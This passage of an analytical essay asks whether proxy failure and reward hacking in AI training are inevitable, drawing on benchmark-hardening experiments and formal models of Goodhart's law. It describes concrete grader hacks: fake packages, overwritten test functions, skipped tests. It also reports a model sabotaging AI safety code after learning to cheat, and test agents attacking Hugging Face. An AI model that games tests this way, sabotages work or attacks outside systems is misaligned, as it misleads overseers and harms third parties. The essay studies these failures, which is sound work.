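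Some apparent treadmills are also just backlogs of existing flaws. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. AI models that the team had told to cheat found three ways to pass without setting up the screen. They installed fake packages with the right names, ran a dummy process that looked like the real one, or replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. All three hacks worked from the start. A developer who discovered them one at a time would go through three rounds of hack and repair, but a list of the three flaws would describe the problem completely.

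The sceptic is right that there is no fifth type here. But an epidemic is also just infection repeated, and whether it grows depends on how many people each patient infects, which no description of a single infection includes. The equivalent for a treadmill is the number of new hacks that each repair makes possible. Suppose a test starts with N flaws, and each repair removes one flaw but introduces r new ones on average. If r is below 1, the expected number of repairs is

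total repairs = N / (1 − r)

With 10 flaws at the start, a developer needs 10 repairs if r is 0, 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected number of repairs has no limit. The sceptic's backlog is the case where r is 0. This invented example leaves out agents that become more capable, but it replaces a dispute about words with a quantity, r, that a team could measure.

### Do repairs create the next hack?

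The best evidence comes from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In this method, one AI model attacks the code that grades a task, and another repairs the flaws it finds. A repair counts only if known honest solutions still pass and a model that has not seen the grading code can still solve the task. The cycle then repeats on the repaired code, for up to 15 rounds.

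One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Grading took place in a separate container, but the system copied the agent's whole folder into it, so the attacker could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer limited the copying to the one file that needed work and added its own tests. The attacker then disabled the function from the NumPy mathematics library that those tests used to compare results. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the attacker's code found it while the tests were running and overwrote it. The fixer then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests, and the attacker switched to skipping tests or ending the program early.

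The NumPy flaw may have been there from the start, while the attacker used an easier hack. But a repair introduced the function that the attacker overwrote next, so at least one repair in this task made the next hack possible.

Zeng and colleagues also compared repeated repair with a single repair. For the single repair, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task before fixing anything. If every flaw is present and visible from the start, the two methods should work about equally well. The table gives the results for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, made the final attacks.

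| Grading code | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded without access to the grading code | Attacks that succeeded with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate container, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks on honest solutions | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair worked better, but this doesn't show how often repairs create hacks. An attacker may keep using the easiest flaw, so the other flaws appear only after someone fixes that one. Repeated repair also gave the fixer many chances to improve the code, while the other method gave it one.

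Repairs can also undo earlier repairs. Zhong and colleagues wrote that each patch "reshapes what the verifier rewards, surfacing the next exploit". They ran the same recorded attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro against successive versions of the grading code for KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time at first, 2% after round 2, 61% after round 5 and never from round 8 onwards. Since the attacks had not changed, a new hack cannot explain the jump at round 5.

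These figures come from versions in which the team had relaxed some overly strict repairs. Before that, the round 5 version stopped all of these attacks but also rejected every honest solution. A test that rejects every solution gives no information, so a falling attack rate alone does not show that a repair has worked.

### Does the price of information rise?

On a treadmill, we should expect the regulator to put more and more resources into a proxy that is no more informative than before. If the regulator is instead working through a backlog of flaws, it should need fewer resources as the flaws run out.

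As a rough check using Zeng and colleagues' figures, suppose half of all attempts are honest and half are attacks by Opus 5 without access to the grading code. In the original environments, 57% of passes would come from honest work. This share would reach 88% by the fifth round of repairs, and ten more rounds would barely change it, which looks like a backlog running out. If the attacker can read the grading code, the share would rise from 48% to 56% by the fifth round and 59% by the fifteenth. The later rounds still help in this case, but a pass remains weak evidence of honest work.

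These attackers followed instructions to cheat, and the team did not train them on their successes. A model in training would keep adapting to each repair, so its treadmill could last longer. The treadmill could also end sooner, because such a model usually can't read the grading code and hasn't been told to cheat.

When a loop stops finding hacks, its attacker may just be too weak to find the ones that remain. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a search that continued until the attacker could not find a successful exploit in any environment. In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench runs, an attacker without access to the grading code stopped after two rounds, yet 20% of a stronger model's attacks still succeeded. When the attacker could read the grading code and the fixers shared their repairs across tasks, the attacker was still finding new hacks after 14 rounds.

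That access gives a regulator more knowledge of the test, which can partly make up for being less capable than the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses Goodhart's law as part of the problem of delegating to a more intelligent successor, where the designer can choose the successor but the successor is better at finding ways around the designer's measures. Zeng and colleagues' weaker model could read the grading code while it searched for flaws, and its repairs cut Opus 5's success rate to 12.1% when Opus 5 had no access to the code. The rate was 25.8% when the weaker model couldn't read the code either.

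There is less evidence on human effort. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. A single figure cannot show whether the effort is rising, but the next clean-up would provide a second one to compare it with.

If John and colleagues are right about cascades, a stricter check at the top of a chain should also improve the lower links, whereas it should leave them unchanged if the chain is only a series of separate failures. A developer could test this by bringing in outside reviewers to judge its finished models' code and seeing whether its hidden tests became a better guide to working code. The hardening experiments cannot test it, because they repaired only the environments and grading code and added no check on the developers above them.

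### What a training team would need to record

| Measurement in each round | One-off failure or backlog | Treadmill |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the pass rate on training tests and on stricter tests that earn no reward | Closes, and stays closed once the flaws run out | Closes after a repair, then reopens |
| Whether a new hack also works on the tests as they were before the last repair | Usually yes | Often no |
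| Training time between a repair and the next hack | Grows, or no hack follows | Stays similar or shrinks |
| Staff time and computing needed for the same accuracy | Falls | Rises |
| Share of honest solutions that pass | Steady if the repairs are careful | May fall as the tests become stricter |

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows one way to make the first measurement. It trained small coding models with a flawed evaluator and used a strict evaluator only to audit them. The strict evaluator must stay out of the reward, or it becomes the next proxy for the models to hack.

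A team can also plant opportunities to hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hides a file with the correct answer and counts any attempt to read it as a hack. A team can compare these counts between rounds without relying on a judge. However, a model might stop using the planted hacks while it learns others, so a falling count would not show that hacking had declined overall.

The last measurement is needed because a repair can make a test harder to cheat but also less fair. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal Bench experiment, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. For one task, debugging a statistical model, the new tests blocked a hack but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method.

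The team also has to check that each repair worked by running the old hack against the new tests. In one of Rajan's experiments, an AI judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one of those fixes. A team that trusted the judge could mistake the return of an old hack for a new round of the treadmill.

Finally, the team should keep one attacker unchanged and test it alongside the current model. If the unchanged attacker starts to succeed more often, the tests have become weaker. If only the current model succeeds more often, it has probably become better at finding hacks, and the latest repair may not be the cause.

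## Is proxy failure inevitable, and what would that mean for AI risk?

The full title of John and colleagues' paper calls proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems". An inherent risk doesn't always lead to failure, and a failure need not be a disaster. People who call proxy failure inevitable may mean any of the four claims in the table, which are listed from weakest to strongest.

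| Claim | In a school system that rewards test scores |
|---|---|
| Pressure always exists | Teachers always have some reason to raise scores without teaching more |
| Some divergence follows | Scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does |
| More optimisation eventually lowers the true goal | Beyond some point, pupils learn less as the pressure on scores grows |
| The loss is catastrophic | Pupils learn so little that the system cannot recover |

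John and colleagues defend only the claim about pressure, and only for complex systems in which the proxy has consequences for the agents. Under that pressure, the proxy usually diverges somewhat from the goal, but not where a physical limit keeps a signal reliable. We cannot tell from examples whether more optimisation must eventually do harm, because a proxy that works today might fail under greater pressure. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models to study the question.

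### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the features she cares about. More of any feature is better, but the features compete for limited resources. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum.

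The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without losing any score, then use the freed resources to raise a feature that does count. Its score would go up, so it had not yet reached the highest-scoring state.

This result does not show that the person is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted features might hardly matter. To show harm, they add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. If compactness holds and at least one omitted feature can fall low enough, full optimisation pushes the person's total value below any given level.

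The proof also assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, which often isn't true in nature. A peacock whose health fell to the minimum could not grow a long tail, because the tail depends on health. The theorem doesn't cover proxies that depend on the omitted feature in this way, although a hack may remove that dependence.

### Neth's example

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests the argument on a world with two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Total value is x + y. Neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

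2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of x and y, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only x and the world starts at (3, 3), the robot might first use the spare resources and then start to trade y for x.

| Stage | x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of y given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
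| Two units of y given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All of y given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but the total rises and then falls. Each unit of y yields less x than the one before, and the last yields only 0.08.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the same robot still finishes with 4.25 of x and no y. But the total was only 4 at the start, so complete optimisation of a bad proxy has left the person slightly better off. Compactness holds from both starting points, so we cannot use it to predict which one will end in a loss. The person who starts at (2, 2) is protected because y cannot go below zero. If y could fall to −1, the total would end at about 3.29, and if y could fall to −10, at about −5.68.

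Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. This makes the condition too strict, because a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so completely optimising the proxy cannot reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, so completely optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than at the start.

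Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, and the robot ends about 2.4 below the best total each time. Actual Balance holds only at (3, 3), where the person loses 1.75.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since part of the condition is that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present. But it replaces an abstract condition with a question people can try to answer about a particular proxy. For a hospital that rewards short waits, the question is whether any reduction in waiting could make up for the worst possible care. Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon the loss arrives. The model also has no rival agents and almost no uncertainty.

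### Why the largest errors matter

A proxy can also fail without any trade-off between features. Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a value of 1, and half are useless, with a value of 0. Each candidate's score is their value plus a random error, and a regulator keeps everyone who scores above a pass mark. The table shows what share of the kept candidates are good for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

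| Pass mark | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a candidate with a very high score is almost certainly good. Huge errors are much more common when errors follow a power law. A candidate who scores 100 must then have had an enormous error, and being good barely raises the chance of scoring that high.

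*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves similar results for goals that vary continuously. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. With power-law errors and a goal with upper and lower limits, the expected value first rises as selection intensifies, then falls back to the average from choosing at random.

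In this model, the goal can fall without limit only if the errors depend on the goal, with the thickest tail for the worst options. Hacks can create this dependence. In the compiler task that Zarov and colleagues audited, the agent that stored its answers far outscored every legitimate compiler, so an exceptionally high score was a sign of cheating.

The paper also simulates a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. The designers' measure underestimates how easily those tastes change, but across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best version scores 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows why a high overall correlation is weak evidence that the option an optimiser picks will do well on the true goal.

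### Stopping in time

If optimising a proxy improves the true goal before harming it, a regulator could stop near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as they optimised the proxy harder. The worlds were artificial and their rewards were random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the pattern occurs in real AI training.

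Their explanation is geometric. At first the policy can move straight towards a higher proxy score, which usually raises the true reward too. When it can go no further in that direction, it has to move along the boundary of what is possible, which may lower the true reward. The same thing happens in Neth's example once the robot has used up the spare resources.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit on how far the proxy's direction could differ from the true reward's. Training ends when the proxy is improving too slowly, relative to how much the policy is changing, to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. The rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule works only if the limit is right, and a designer who cannot measure the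 true goal may have trouble setting it.

A regulator can also keep going and change the proxy. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small increase in x takes about four times the resources of the same increase in y. If the person switches the proxy to y at that point, the total can rise from 6 towards 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching proxies in this way can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, each new proxy covers the features that currently matter most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also not interfere with the switching.

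Neth objects that choosing the right proxy each time requires measuring every feature and how much it matters. Someone who could do that would not need a proxy. He prefers a more modest policy of watching whether things are getting better or worse and stopping when they get worse. Even this may fail if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

Maier and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. They argue that what a trained model does never fully matches what its developers intend. Whether this mismatch leads to harm depends on the tail of the error, which nobody can measure because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider harm a "plausible default". Since no one can find the turning point in advance, they want developers to stop optimising early or restrict the size of the model.

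The claim about the default is a judgement, not a theorem. An unknown tail could be thin or thick, and Maier and colleagues argue for a thick one because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many features unconstrained. Developers may also be able to detect a turning point that they couldn't predict, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with a separate medical test. But nobody can know how strict the limit should be without knowing where the turning point is. A developer can leave a safety margin, but the stopping rule in the simulated worlds shows how much can be lost through caution.

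### From a loss to a catastrophe

Performance on the true goal may fall from its peak and still end above where it started. The loss would be catastrophic only if the proxy omits something vital, the system can drive that thing very low, and people fail to intervene while they still can.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove when this will happen. They consider a highly capable system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve its score but raise the risk of a major blackout. They attribute the danger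 to the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent could not make these changes.

They measure how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. D measures how much the designer has to improve on the share of outcomes that would be safe by luck. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

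That is less than many photographs take up, so the formula alone does not make safety impractical. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable. The conclusion depends on these rough guesses.

It also depends on how well preferences generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, but a person who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real preferences probably lie in between, and the paper leaves that case to later work.

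Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to an objective that nobody updates, so it doesn't cover a developer who repairs the measure after each failure. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix them. They also prove that under mild conditions a system with limited capabilities can do some good even with a crude objective. In their model, "catastrophe" means falling below a chosen threshold that is no higher than what an untrained system would achieve, so it need not mean human extinction.

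Maier and colleagues base their argument for loss of control on a different idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with many different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Optimisation would then favour systems that resist correction, and people could no longer protect themselves by changing the proxy. This step is the most important in their argument, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of proxies, because a system could pursue a bad proxy and still let people switch it off.

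### Is AI training a special case?

Several features of AI training should make proxy failure worse than in most of the older examples. Training searches hard for high scores, and newer models find more hacks, as Rajan's attacks on unchanged tests showed. Each round is also fast. A model can learn a hack within a single training run, while cuckoo finches and prinias took decades to change their egg colours.

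There are also few independent regulators. In a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a diverse and changing population of agents limits proxy failure, which makes a single global proxy especially dangerous. Three independent judges that each miss a hack 20% of the time will all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it 20% of the time. A few companies train the most widely used models, and they often use related models as judges, so AI training may be closer to the second case.

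A November 2025 study by Anthropic suggests that hacking can also lead to harm outside the task where a model learned it. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

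None of the theorems describes this kind of spread, because they deal only with what a system sacrifices to raise its score. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The harm seems to have depended on what the model learned from cheating, not just on how far it pushed the score. The researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable and told the model about the hacks beforehand, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

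The strongest reason for optimism is that proxy failure in nature is usually partial, as with the claws of fiddler crabs. But this evidence is biased, because biologists mostly study species that survived. A lineage whose preference for extravagant ornaments drove it extinct would leave no mating displays to observe. Evolution also continues in other populations when one dies out, whereas people may have no backup if they depend on a single AI system.

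Developers can correct failures much faster than evolution can. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that correction may keep pace if developers repair the measure itself instead of banning hacks one at a time. Developers also have to notice the failure before it does irreversible damage.

An incident in July 2026 bears on both conditions. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

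If METR is right, an interest in a score led the agents to attack a real company that had no stake in their results. That is some evidence that proxy-seeking can cause harm well beyond the test. But it is only one incident, METR inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and the incident doesn't show that the harm would keep growing with more optimisation. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI says it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The people in charge regained control only after the agents had finished.
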